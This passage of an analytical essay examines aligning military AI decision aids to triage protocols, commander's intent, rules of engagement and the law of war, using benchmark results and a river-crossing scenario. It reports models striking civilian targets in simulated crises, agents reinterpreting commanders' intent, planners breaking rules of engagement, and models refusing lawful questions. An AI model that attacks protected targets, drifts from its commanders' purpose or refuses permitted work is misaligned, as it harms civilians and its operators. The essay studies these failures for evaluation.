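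The soldiers then took a combat first-aid course that ended with a mass-casualty exercise, and 117 of them answered open questions about it. In a companion study of the answers, Kelly, Haller and colleagues (2026) found that soldiers valued SALT as a shared language as much as a procedure. One wrote that the communication "makes the hand-off easier when the medic arrives". Some remained uneasy about declaring anyone Expectant. These are impressions collected right after a course, but they fit the claim that a common protocol helps people hand over casualties to each other.

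At Fort Bragg, a free video that needs no instructor brought untrained soldiers to 82%, so an aid that only applies SALT has to do better than that, or keep people at that level when they are tired and frightened.

### Teaching the protocol to a language model

An aid's makers can check its answers against a triage protocol. Researchers at Kitware did this with simulated casualties and three protocols: SALT, START and BCD Sieve.

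START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) is an older system, and *Syn-STARTS* (Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most widely adopted in the world. Casualties who can walk get a green tag. Those who don't breathe even after a responder opens the airway get a black one. According to StatPearls, a medical reference work, casualties get a red tag if they take more than 30 breaths a minute, have no pulse at the wrist or slow capillary refill, or can't follow simple commands. Everyone else gets a yellow tag. BCD Sieve, which *Paediatric major incident triage* identifies as the British military's tool for adults, relies more heavily on vital signs than SALT does.

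Clipp, Webb and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Triage Tagging Protocols Using a Synthetic Dataset*, generated 10,000 casualties to match US military demographics and the wounds of past wars. About half of the injuries were to the arms and legs and over a third to the head and neck, according to Kitware's *In The Moment*. The researchers simulated each casualty's physiology for the first 15 minutes after injury. They then applied each protocol and its treatments, and ran the simulation for another 45 minutes to see who survived.

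Survival was highest under SALT because of its treatments, which include positioning the airway, controlling bleeding and decompressing the chest with a needle. BCD Sieve omits needle decompression, and START as the researchers implemented it leaves bleeding untreated. Nobody received further care after triage, and casualties didn't compete for supplies or transport, so tag colour could not affect survival. The experiment is therefore good evidence for treating people while sorting them, but it can't show whether SALT would pick the right person when only one can be evacuated. The simulator also failed to produce stable patients for about 15% of the set, because it can't model obesity.

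Veenhuis, Bray and colleagues, in *Aligning a Large Language Model Protocol-Based Medical Triage Decision Making*, then tested a language model on a subset of 1,000 casualties. The model read a short description of each casualty's condition 15 minutes after injury and chose a tag. The researchers compared this tag with the one an ordinary program had calculated from the protocol's rules. With no protocol in its prompt, the model underestimated severity, assigning more green and yellow tags than red ones, and its tags didn't match any of the three protocols well. Adding a protocol to the prompt improved the match for all three. Adding worked examples, each with a description, a tag and an explanation, improved it further, and the closest match was with START.

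The baseline aid tends to choose milder categories, which could be dangerous because an emergency patient tagged green or yellow may have to wait behind less urgent cases.

Under SALT and BCD Sieve, the model tagged Delayed casualties as Immediate more often when the researchers added examples. This error, called over-triage, causes deaths when resources are short, because people who could have waited take the places of people who can't. Lerner and colleagues cite a review that found a nearly linear relation between over-triage and poor outcomes in mass-casualty events. If A's leg wound counted as Delayed, the same mistake would give A the same tag as B, and the tags would no longer determine who gets the seat.

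Veenhuis and colleagues suspect that the worked examples contained too few Delayed casualties, and plan to choose a more representative set. They may be right, though this is more plausible for SALT than for BCD Sieve, which Clipp and colleagues found results in more yellow tags than the others. Delayed may also be a hard category to identify. In *Virtual Reality Simulation for Assessment of Hemorrhage Control and SALT Triage Performance*, Kman, Way and colleagues (2025) put 282 ambulance staff, medical students and junior doctors through a simulated subway bombing with eleven victims. Participants tagged 75.8% of all victims correctly but only 50% of the Delayed ones. Under SALT, a Delayed casualty passes the four checks but has more than minor injuries, so no single sign marks the category. This doesn't fully explain the results either, because START's yellow category also consists of whoever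 is left over, and the examples helped there.

Overall accuracy can hide such faults. Hagiwara and colleagues tested six language models on hundreds of START cases and found that each had its own pattern of errors, such as confusing Immediate with Delayed. GPT-4's accuracy fell when the researchers changed only the proportion of cases in each category. Newer models have since overtaken all six and may make far fewer errors, but anyone buying a protocol-aligned aid should still ask for its results by category.

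An ordinary program produced the reference tags, so a force with clean measurements doesn't need a language model to apply SALT's rules. The model is useful when the information arrives as a medic's description. Somebody also has to collect that information. In *Automated Clinical Decision Support for Triage and Monitoring of Military Casualties*, a study at the US Army Institute of Surgical Research, Williams, Caldwell and colleagues asked twelve triage specialists what an automated system should measure. At least nine in ten of those who answered chose heart rate and blood oxygen, which sensors can read. But the panel also agreed on checks that a person has to make, such as shaking a casualty and shouting to see if they respond, and the researchers list these as a limit on full automation.

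### Which protocol?

The same panel's rankings are a reason to question SALT. Over three rounds of surveys, the specialists ranked five triage systems for mass-casualty events. They put the Defense Department's older war-surgery scheme first, START second and SALT third. For well-resourced settings, they put SALT last. If the Army's experts prefer other protocols, an aid aligned to SALT follows a standard that some of its most experienced users would not have chosen.

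The ranking may reflect familiarity more than merit, since only two of the twelve had ever used SALT, while seven had used the Defense Department's scheme and six had used START. The choice between SALT and the Defense Department's scheme also matters less than it seems. Kelly notes that SALT builds on the Delayed, Immediate, Minimal and Expectant categories that the military has used since the Korean War.

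Current US military guidance contains a more serious disagreement. The Committee on Tactical Combat Casualty Care (CoTCCC) writes the guidelines that American forces use for battlefield first aid. *Triage in Action* (2025), which supports the committee's decision to change its triage method, reports that responders did not use formal tools with coloured tags and five categories in 93% of the military mass-casualty events under review. They preferred a simple split, such as urgent or not urgent. The committee responded with its own method, set out in *Supplement A (Triage in TCCC) to TCCC Guidelines*. On a first pass, responders treat immediate threats to life and separate urgent from nonurgent casualties. On a second, they sort everyone into urgent, priority and routine, the categories the military already uses to request evacuation.

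The committee's May 2026 edition of the guidelines, CoTCCC's *Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC) Guidelines* (2026), still refers responders to this supplement. But Kelly, Haller and colleagues cite both the 2021 manual and a May 2026 field manual on casualty evacuation as Army doctrine that specifies SALT. An Army medic can now face two official methods, so a builder who promises to align an aid to "the protocol" has to say which one. The evidence doesn't settle which method to use. In September 2025, when the new method was a few months old, a military committee on casualty care during evacuation was still encouraging the services' laboratories to test it, according to the Joint Trauma System's *CoERCCC 03 04 Sep 2025 Meeting Highlights* (2025).

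The running case shows where the methods part. All of them put B in their most urgent category, and none puts A there. They disagree about C. Under SALT, C is Expectant. Under START, C is red, because C breathes but can't follow commands, and START has no separate category for someone who is alive but beyond saving. Under the committee's method, C would probably be routine, a category for people with minimal injuries as well as those whom responders expect to die. A could be routine too, so a commander who saw only the labels might not know which of the two was dying. (The supplement's longer commentary does list expectant as a category of its own.)

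Supporters of protocols can fairly say that this disagreement is narrower than the one between medics. Every method here sends B ahead of A, while a medic who favours their own unit would send A. An organisation can also resolve a conflict between two documents by revising one, and software makers can update an aid on the day the revision takes effect. The finding that responders abandoned formal tools in 93% of events is harder to answer. An aid might remove the burden that made them do so, by keeping track of the steps and doing the sorting. But if medics must enter several observations for each casualty, they may abandon the aid too, as responders did the coloured tags.

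### How often SALT is right

The scores from Fort Bragg and the virtual subway measure how well people apply SALT, not whether its categories match what patients turn out to need. When the committee proposed SALT in 2008, it acknowledged that nobody had validated it and that the field had no agreed measure of a correct triage decision.

Researchers have since proposed such measures. Tiyawat, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage*, applied SALT to the records of 3,097 adults from a trauma centre in Milwaukee. They compared the results with consensus criteria that assign a patient's "true" category from diagnoses, clinical findings and the care the patient later needed. SALT identified 68.6% of the patients who were truly Immediate and correctly kept 71.8% of the others out of that category.

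About 15% of the Milwaukee patients were truly Immediate. In a mass-casualty event with 100 similar patients, at the same error rates, SALT would correctly tag 10 of the 15 Immediate patients and miss 5. It would also tag about 24 of the other 85 as Immediate, so a medic would see about 34 red tags, only 10 of them on people who most needed the first seats. An aid that followed SALT perfectly would make the same errors.

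However, the results depend heavily on the standard used. When the standard was instead a score calculated from consciousness, breathing rate and blood pressure, SALT identified 94.9% of Immediate patients but only 1.3% of Delayed ones. The patients and their SALT tags were the same in both comparisons. The score put only 7.5% of patients in the Delayed category, while SALT put 65.8% there.

A defender could add that the Milwaukee patients were a poor test of a battlefield protocol. Their average age was 55, half had been hurt in falls, and the researchers had to substitute other criteria for the clinician's judgement that SALT requires. The tags still distinguished patients by their risk of death, and 14.3% of those tagged Immediate died, compared with 1.1% of those tagged Delayed. Supporters of the operator's standard also have no better figures. A high alignment score in ITM is not evidence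 that more of the wounded survive. SALT's accuracy is modest, but researchers know roughly what it is and can try to improve it.

### Order within a category

SALT gives a medic with one evacuation seat and four Immediate casualties no way to choose among them. Lerner and colleagues concede that some people within a category will need treatment sooner than others, and that deciding whom to treat or transport first needs more work. This matters for a decision aid because a useful ranking often has to order casualties within the same category.

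The Sacco Triage Method, one of the nine systems that the SALT committee reviewed, uses a proprietary algorithm to calculate a priority score for each casualty from vital signs and the resources available. In simulations by its creators, it led to higher expected survival than START but took about 45 seconds per patient, compared with 30 for START. The same panel of experts helped to develop and test the method, so its advantage may be smaller in independent tests. The extra time would matter less for software that already has the vital signs.

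Supporters of aligning to a protocol can reply that a force could write its own order. An expert panel did something similar for Kman and colleagues' virtual bombing, using SALT to define an ideal sequence for attending to the eleven victims. Among the participants, 19% followed it exactly and 82% made three errors or fewer. But the experts could study each invented patient at leisure, and a general rule would have to work for casualties nobody had seen before. The operator's preferences could also set the order, since the protocol does not rank the remaining candidates. If neither the force nor the operator supplies an order, the model's priorities will determine which of the four Immediate casualties comes first.

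## Aligning the aid to commander's intent

A triage protocol covers the situations its writers foresaw. In other situations, armed forces rely on commander's intent, and an aid's makers could align the aid to that intent. The aid would then rank options by how well each serves the commander's purpose.

Intent is central to mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces the idea to Prussian reformers who concluded, after Napoleon defeated Prussia, that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), NATO has since adopted mission command as its overarching philosophy, and British, Canadian and Australian forces also profess it, although armies differ considerably in how they practise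 it.

### What an intent statement contains

A US Army intent statement may have three parts. The purpose explains why the operation matters to the wider campaign. The key tasks are things the force as a whole must do, such as controlling a piece of ground. The end state describes the condition the commander wants friendly forces, the enemy, the terrain and civilians to be in when the operation ends. Australian doctrine lists purpose, method and end state, so an Australian commander also says something about how the force will carry out the operation.

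The Army wants all this in a brief paragraph so that soldiers two levels down can remember it without the order in front of them. Software can store a statement of any length, so a commander could write a more detailed one for an aid, but the soldiers and the aid would then be using different texts.

Each commander's intent must also fit within the intent of the commander two levels up, so a company commander should know what both the battalion and the brigade are trying to achieve.

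When orders no longer make sense, subordinates have a duty to act within the commander's intent. The Army calls this disciplined initiative. If there is time, they first try to reach their commander. Otherwise, they must depart from their orders, after considering whether the action would further the higher commander's intent and whether the benefit is worth the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation. If they are unsure whether to call or act, and the opportunity is about to pass, they should act and report afterwards.

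### One statement, two situations

Suppose a battalion is retreating east across a river, and its commander issues this intent:

> The purpose is to get the battalion behind the river, fit to defend it. The key tasks are to keep a bridge open until the last unit has crossed, then destroy it. The end state is the whole battalion on the east bank by dawn, with no bridge left for the enemy.

Suppose the operator is a captain whose company has orders to guard the north bridge until midnight. At ten o'clock a flood carries the bridge away. The radio is dead, and the captain sees the battalion's vehicles turn towards the south bridge, two miles off, which nobody is guarding. An aid that followed only the order would rank staying first. Even without a rule about floods, an aid aligned to the commander's intent would rank moving to the south bridge first, because the battalion still needs a bridge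 and the company is no longer protecting one.

By five in the morning the company holds the south bridge and has laid explosives on it. Enemy tanks are ten minutes away, and a platoon of thirty soldiers is still on the west bank, twenty minutes from the bridge. The captain can destroy the bridge now and strand the platoon, or wait and risk the tanks capturing the bridge. The commander's end state is to have the whole battalion across and no bridge left, but the commander never said which matters more, so two good officers could choose differently.

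The brigade commander's intent might help. If the brigade wants the enemy kept west of the river for two days while reinforcements arrive, destroying the bridge looks better. If the brigade's intent doesn't help either, the ranking will depend on the captain's attributes or on the priorities the model acquired in training.

Commander's intent can have less influence in the single-seat evacuation case, where the law of war prohibits sending A first for the sake of the mission.

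### The argument for intent

The flooded bridge shows what supporters value most, which is that a commander's purpose can still guide action after the plan fails. The Army's own example is the invasion of Sicily in July 1943, when high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers who were supposed to form a buffer ahead of a landing from the sea. Far from their drop zones, small groups attacked whatever enemy positions, roads and communication lines they found, and the most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. The Army chose a success as its example, and those soldiers had trained together for the operation, so the story is better evidence for mission command among people than for software that reads a written statement of intent.

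Intent can also change as fast as the mission does, because a commander can issue a new one in minutes. Measuring a new personal profile or revising a manual takes much longer.

An intent statement also has more authority than a profile. A profile is inferred from someone's answers to invented cases and may include habits that the person would disown, while the commander chose the words of the intent statement and can correct them. Under Army doctrine, the commander remains responsible for what subordinates do with delegated authority, so the aid would be following someone who has to answer for the result.

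Hepworth and colleagues apply the argument to machines. They argue that as robots become more autonomous, people should command them through intent instead of controlling each action. But they don't think all of mission command transfers to machines. They say a machine can meet several of mission command's principles in some roles but not in others.

### An aid for commanders

The medical aids described so far mostly serve junior operators. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a targeting tool for senior commanders, in partnership with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Its software agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options "within seconds". Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, supply much of the technology. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform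 AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the tool does not select or strike targets by itself.

With an aid like this, the operator may be the same commander who wrote the intent, but the choice of alignment target still matters. A commander may be bold by temperament but intend, in this operation, to avoid widening the war. An aid tuned to the commander's attributes might rank the riskiest strikes first, while one tuned to the intent would rank them near the bottom. The Pentagon announced how quickly the aid would deliver options, but not what standard it would use to rank them.

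A network of agents also creates more points at which a commander's purpose can be lost. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, a Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network says that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

### Putting intent into software

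One approach is to write orders in a format that machines can read. Coalition Battle Management Language provided a format for orders, plans and reports that command systems, simulations and automated forces could process. *Approaches to Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2018), the report of a NATO workshop, describes the language's focus as conveying commander's intent. A later standard, C2SIM, combines the language with a format for describing a scenario's starting conditions.

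In the river case, such a message could specify for the captain's aid which company should guard which bridge until what time. These instructions would be unambiguous, but they would be useless once the bridge was gone. The aid could work out what to do next only if the message also recorded that the company was guarding the bridge so that the battalion could cross. Someone would have to link every task to its purpose correctly when entering it.

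Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has a newer standard, Assured Intent Messaging, which it tested in Texas in March 2026 with equipment from ten supplier teams (Dstl, 2026). One operator controlled sensors, uncrewed vehicles, target-designation tools and ground-launched missiles. The messages are small enough for weak networks, and each system receives only those it needs. Dstl says they carry "clear, reliable instructions", which are closer to orders than to intent in the doctrinal sense. The trial showed that machines from different makers could act on shared instructions, which is a separate problem from recognising when an instruction no longer serves its purpose.

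DARPA's CODORD programme aims to let people add rules to a system by speaking them or uploading documents. The system would answer questions with logical proofs that cite those rules. SoldierMod reports that Robert Gerbracht, a Marine colonel at DARPA, could imagine letting an AI write orders, but would first need assurance that it could pass on his intent. Logic suits rules better than purposes, because rules state what is required or forbidden. Even so, a logical system might have warned the captain at dawn that no available option satisfied the whole end state.

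The alternative is to give a language model the intent in plain words. *COA-GPT* (2024), sponsored by the Army Research Laboratory, uses a model with a knowledge base and constraints in its prompt. Staff officers describe the mission, the model proposes courses of action, and they revise these in conversation until the staff choose one. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes software that would extract from the written order the intents of the commanders one and two levels up. It leaves unwritten tasks, which a commander infers from the intent, to the commander's judgement. Guarding the south bridge was one such task, and inferring it is harder than extracting the text of an order.

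### Do models keep to an intent?

There is little direct evidence. The closest test is in *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026), which gave four small language models ten "mission intent commands" in plain language. The table shows how often each model succeeded under the study's hybrid scoring rule. The study also used a strict rule.

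| Type of command | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline control | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Unknown vehicle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Mission recovery | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Several events at once | 100% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Policy limits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The ten commands were split into five groups, an average of two per group, so a score of 0 or 100% may rest on a single command. The smallest model did best, which suggests that size was not the deciding factor. Much stronger models now exist. The failures are more informative than the percentages. Some models sent several agents to the east gate and left other gates uncovered. The study also found that models sometimes made decisions that looked reasonable but did not fully meet the operational requirements, an error that a hurried officer could easily miss.

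Larger military benchmarks test things other than alignment to commander's intent. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026), for example, tested 21 commercial models on 519 prompts drawn from the law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulations.

DARPA's ASIMOV programme funds benchmarks for the ethical performance of autonomous weapons. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) calls adherence to commander's intent "a key facet" of the work, but intent appears there as one entry in a list of things that a benchmark might observe, alongside rules of engagement and estimates of collateral damage. The programme's targets concern the quality of the benchmark, which should be able to assess 80% of test cases in the first phase and 95% in the second, return the correct readiness level in 68% and then 95% of trials, and need as few inputs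 as possible. A contractor could meet all of these targets without showing that any weapon follows a commander's intent. When DARPA named seven contractors in December 2024, the programme's manager said they did not know whether the goal was even possible (DARPA, 2024).

Kitware, one of the seven, has since helped write *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a DARPA-funded benchmark that uses the readiness levels ASIMOV proposed. *REBAR* tested a simulated drone that searched for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, in 215 configurations. The drone recognised objects well and usually accomplished its mission, but it did poorly at refraining from marking targets near civilian bystanders, even in easy configurations. A commander who wants a radar found will usually also want bystanders spared, even if the order doesn't mention them, so a high rate of mission success is weak evidence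 that a drone follows the commander's intent.

In another demonstration, Diller and colleagues changed only the order of priority among the drone's targets, and the drone took a different route. This slightly supports aligning aids to intent, since it shows software responding to changed priorities. But a ranked list is much easier for software to follow than a paragraph of commander's intent.

A better test would hold the situation fixed and vary the intent, to see whether the aid's ranking changes when it should. It would also reword the intent without changing its meaning, to check that the ranking stays the same. The commander who wrote the intent could then grade the results.

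### How intent can mislead an aid

A commander's intent is deliberately vague, because detail would take away the freedom that mission command gives subordinates. As a result, the priorities of an aid's model can be mistaken for the commander's. At the south bridge, an aid could cite the intent to support either waiting or destroying the bridge. Commanders can be more specific when they need to be. Army doctrine allows tighter control of operations that depend on close timing, such as the landing phase of an air assault, and the battalion commander could have added that the bridge must be destroyed by five o'clock whatever happens. But commanders can do this only for dilemmas they foresee. In other cases, the aid should tell the captain that the intent is not specific enough to choose between the options.

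Lost communications cause a different problem. Overnight the brigade commander may have decided to counter-attack across the river, which would make the south bridge worth saving, but the captain's aid would still be using last evening's statement. Doctrine allows for breaks in contact, and an intent usually stays valid for longer than detailed orders. But a captain who saw friendly tanks heading west might guess that the plan had changed, and an aid would miss this unless its makers had designed it to detect such signs. It could at least display the age of its statement. Small messages like Dstl's also make an update more likely to get through.

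Software can also stop following an intent that is still current. DARPA's call for proposals *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026) reports that individual agents often lose coherence over repeated interactions. This makes current multi-agent systems a poor fit for missions that need thousands of reasoning steps and steady adherence to commander's intent. DICE will fund controls to keep agents aligned over long missions, so DARPA evidently regards the problem as unsolved.

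Commanders at two levels may want incompatible things, even when their intents are meant to nest. Here the battalion commander wants everyone across, and the brigade commander wants the enemy kept out. Army doctrine leans towards the higher commander. The current manual quotes a 1941 predecessor under which a decision is sound if it furthers the higher commander's intentions. An aid that applied this rule would advise a captain to put the brigade commander's wishes above those of the captain's immediate superior, and so to leave 30 soldiers behind. The aid would be more useful if it compared the two statements of intent earlier in the evening, when the battalion commander issued the second one, and pointed out the conflict while both commanders could still talk.

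The most serious worry is that an aid may follow the wording of an order but defeat its purpose. If the order is to leave no bridge for the enemy, the aid might recommend destroying a railway bridge downstream that the rest of the division needs. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) describes a related risk with agents built on language models. These agents break each command into sub-goals and reorder them as circumstances change, so the model ends up reinterpreting what the commander meant. The paper says this risk probably "cannot be mitigated".

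Human subordinates reinterpret their orders too, and mission command depends on it, but they also have ways of catching mistakes. In an April 1864 letter, Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman replied within days, adding that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant, a consequence of the plan that he had worked out himself. An aid could do the same by restating the intent, listing the sub-goals it has drawn from it, and waiting for the commander to correct them. This takes time, and a model that restates an intent well may still fail to act on it, so the commander would need to check its recommendations as well as its summary.

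## Aligning the aid to rules of engagement and the law of war

Commander's intent describes what subordinates are to achieve. Rules of engagement limit the force they may use to achieve it, and the law of war limits what those rules can authorise. An aid aligned to the rules of engagement and the law of war would recommend only actions that both allow, regardless of who is using it or what the commander wants.

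### How the rules work

Armed forces usually have standing rules of engagement, which apply by default, and add rules for particular operations. Some rules restate the law, such as the ban on attacking hospitals. Others express policy: a government that fears a wider war may forbid strikes near a neutral border. Others meet an operational need, such as sparing a bridge that the force will want to use later. The rules can therefore be stricter than the law, but they can't authorise what the law forbids.

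Forces differ in how they treat actions that no rule of engagement mentions. American commanders may generally use any lawful weapon or tactic that no rule restricts. Commanders operating under NATO rules generally need a rule that authorises force beyond self-defence. An aid's makers have to know which default applies, because the same list of rules leaves many more options open under the American default.

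Mission-specific rules don't remove a unit's right to defend itself. American commanders keep both the right and the duty to respond to a hostile act, such as incoming fire, or to hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force. A question in the benchmark by Johns and colleagues, based on Marine Corps training material, covers how much force this allows. The response may be more intense than the attack, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what the defence requires.

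### Removing options

An intent gives an aid something to pursue, while rules remove options and leave the rest unranked. In a given situation *s*, the permitted set is:

P(s) = A(s) ∩ L(s) ∩ [R(s) ∪ D(s)]

A(s) is the set of available actions, L(s) the lawful ones, R(s) those the rules of engagement allow, and D(s) those that count as self-defence. The formula keeps an action if it is available, lawful, and either allowed by the rules of engagement or necessary for self-defence.

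The captain at the south bridge has enemy tanks ten minutes away, a platoon still on the west bank, and refugees crossing the bridge. The captain could destroy the bridge, hold it and wait, fire on the tanks as they pass through the village on the far side, or withdraw. Suppose the rules forbid destroying a bridge while civilians are on it, and forbid firing into the village without the brigade's approval. That leaves waiting and withdrawing. Once the last refugee is across, the captain may also destroy the bridge. If the tanks start shelling the company, the captain may fire back, as long as the return fire respects the law's limits on harm to the villagers. The rules never determine whether waiting is better than withdrawing.

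A commander's intent also allows trade-offs that rules do not. The commander might accept a slower crossing to reduce losses, but may not destroy the bridge while refugees are on it, however much time that would save.

### Writing the rules into software

The best-known early attempt is the "ethical governor", which the American roboticist Ronald Arkin designed in the late 2000s for armed robots and named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sat between the software that proposed an attack and the weapon. It first checked that at least one rule required the attack and that none forbade it. It then searched for a weapon and aiming point that would keep expected civilian harm acceptable, given the target's importance. If it found none, the robot held its fire. Arkin's team demonstrated this in simulation, where the software could be told that a site was a cemetery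 or that a group was hostile. A real robot would have to work out such facts itself, and the governor's checks could fail if the robot got them wrong.

Formal rule languages express obligations, permissions and prohibitions in logic. DARPA's CODORD programme, which uses logical proofs, takes this approach. The main difficulty is handling exceptions. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion, but the captain's ban on firing into the village lapses when the tanks open fire. A rule language therefore has to specify which rules override others.

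Some rules are easy to write this way. Air-defence crews work under one of three weapons control statuses. Under "weapons free" they may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly, under "weapons tight" only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. Airspace closures are easier still, because they can be drawn on a map. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that chooses among 8,640 possible plans for an air strike and removes any whose strike route crosses airspace closed under the rules of engagement. Even this check is incomplete, because the aircraft sent to suppress enemy air defences may stray into closed airspace during the mission, a risk the planner has to learn from simulated missions.

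In a wargame simulator, a planner trained without hard limits broke at least one such limit in 44% of test missions. The 44% includes missions with lost aircraft or low fuel, so breaches of the rules of engagement may account for only a small part of it. Bagci and colleagues propose a method that removes plans a learned model predicts are too risky. It kept the estimated violation rate at or below 5% in all five scenarios.

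They also show why a buyer shouldn't accept an average breach rate. A plan that never breaks a limit in one situation but breaks one 10% of the time in another, equally common situation still meets a 5% standard overall. In their tests, one planner that limited only the average met its target but broke limits almost four times as often as allowed in one scenario.

If the aid uses a language model, its makers can put the rules in the prompt in plain words. This is convenient, but the model may not follow them, as happened with one of the small models in the *Policy-Aware* tests. Johns and colleagues recommend adding a separate program that checks the model's output against doctrine and refers doubtful cases to a person.

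### How well models comply

Models answer questions about the rules fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions that Johns and colleagues wrote, average scores ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The models did worse when they had to weigh competing values or apply proportionality under uncertainty.

Noticing that a rule applies is harder than answering a question about it. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945 and asked each for a course of action. When the law constrained the choice, Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92.0% of the time, while Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, complied 31.0% of the time. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of violations and attacks on protected sites for 27%. Models that identified more legal constraints also complied more often, which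 suggests that most violations were oversights.

If so, prompting a model to think about the law first should help, and it did slightly. Five of the models could reason at length before answering, which raised their compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B to run on weaker hardware had a much larger effect in the other direction, reducing its compliance to 7.5%. Aids that have to work without a network are the most likely to use models compressed like this. The exact scores call for some caution because three of the nine models, including Claude, also served on the panel that judged the answers.

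*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested behaviour over a longer period. In each of 90 simulated crises, one model played six nations for 14 turns. At least one nation struck a purely civilian target in 16.7% of runs with Gemini-2.5, about a third with GPT-4o and 66.7% with LLaMA-3.1. Across models, expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

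The nations chose from a menu of 30 actions that included bombing a refugee camp and a hospital. A permitted set would have removed those options before the menu reached the model, which is simpler than training the model to decline them. It would not have dealt with the 15 to 17 strikes per run on dual-use targets, such as power stations and bridges, because whether those strikes are lawful depends on the harm and the military advantage in each case.

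The models in these three tests are no longer the best available, and newer ones would probably do better. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models, including some newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Each model received ten to twelve planning documents per scenario and was asked to analyse the mission. The models did best at listing the constraints on the operation, where they met 72% of the experts' requirements. They met 33% on judgements they had to infer because no document stated them.

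A model can also be too restrictive and refuse to help an air-defence officer who asks whether a lawful shot is allowed. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the *WARBENCH* scenarios. Refusals were rare in the tests by Johns and colleagues, but two models declined questions about weapons control status, apparently because terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" triggered their safety filters.

### Hostile intent and proportionality

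The most troublesome rules depend on terms that a sensor can't measure. Hostile intent, for example, is a state of mind that soldiers infer from behaviour. At a checkpoint, the aid's builder might substitute a speed threshold and flag any car that passes the warning sign at more than 50 kilometres an hour. But a man driving his wife to a maternity ward might also go that fast, and a bomber who learns the threshold will stay below it.

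Two officers who see the same car may need different amounts of evidence before they fire. If personal attributes matter anywhere in rules of engagement, they probably matter where a vague term leaves room for discretion. Even when an aid is aligned to the rules, somebody still has to set how much evidence is enough.

"Proportionate" also has two meanings. In self-defence, it limits force to what the defence requires. In an attack, it forbids civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Software that applied the self-defence test to an attack could approve an air strike because a smaller bomb would not destroy the target, however many civilians lived nearby. The test for attacks is also hard to apply because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so lawyers who agree on every fact may disagree on whether an attack is proportionate.

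Encoding the law can still help. Li and colleagues had three experts in military law turn principles such as proportionality into checklists based on past cases. On 27 scenarios, five AI models judging compliance agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time with the checklists and 71.1% without them. With the checklists, they also flagged fewer lawful decisions as violations, 6.2% instead of 20.0%. However, each scenario took three to five hours to verify and annotate, while the captain at the bridge has ten minutes and far less reliable facts.

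### Article 12 and the medic's preferences

The most important rule for triage is clearer. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention requires a party to a conflict to care for wounded soldiers in its power without adverse distinction by nationality, race, religion, political opinion or similar criteria, and says that "Only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which publishes the standard commentary on the Conventions, gives the general principle that nationality does not justify treating one patient before another.

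Article 12 rules out affiliation focus as a ground for priority. In the worked example by Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, the aid that put the medic's comrade first gave a reason that the article excludes. A medic's score on this attribute may accurately predict what the medic would do, but the aid is lawful only at the setting where affiliation has no influence.

Merit focus, or ranking patients by blame, also conflicts with the law of war. A medic with a strong merit focus might make a wounded enemy who threw a grenade wait until the people it injured had been treated. *Wounded Combatants, Military Medical Personnel, and the Dilemma of Collateral Risk* quotes the ICRC's 2016 commentary, in which the "decisive criterion" for being wounded or sick is "being in need of medical care". How the person came to need it doesn't matter. Someone who keeps fighting loses the protection given to the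 wounded, but this is because of what they are doing now, not what they deserve.

The other attributes ITM has studied raise different questions. The answers below are interpretations of the text, since no court has ruled on this kind of aid.

| Attribute | What it favours | Lawful ground for priority? |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation focus | The medic's own unit | No |
| Merit focus | Those less to blame | No |
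| Most lives saved | Those likelier to survive, or at the low end the most critical | Yes, both are medical |
| Quality of life | Those likelier to recover good function | Doubtful |
| Search or stay | Looking for more casualties, or treating the one at hand | Article 12 doesn't settle it |
| Personal safety | The medic's own safety | Article 12 doesn't settle it |

Quality of life is a doubtful criterion because Cohn and colleagues count the ability to return to duty as an example of good function. A forecast of recovery is medical, but a patient's ability to fight again is not an urgent medical reason to prefer them.

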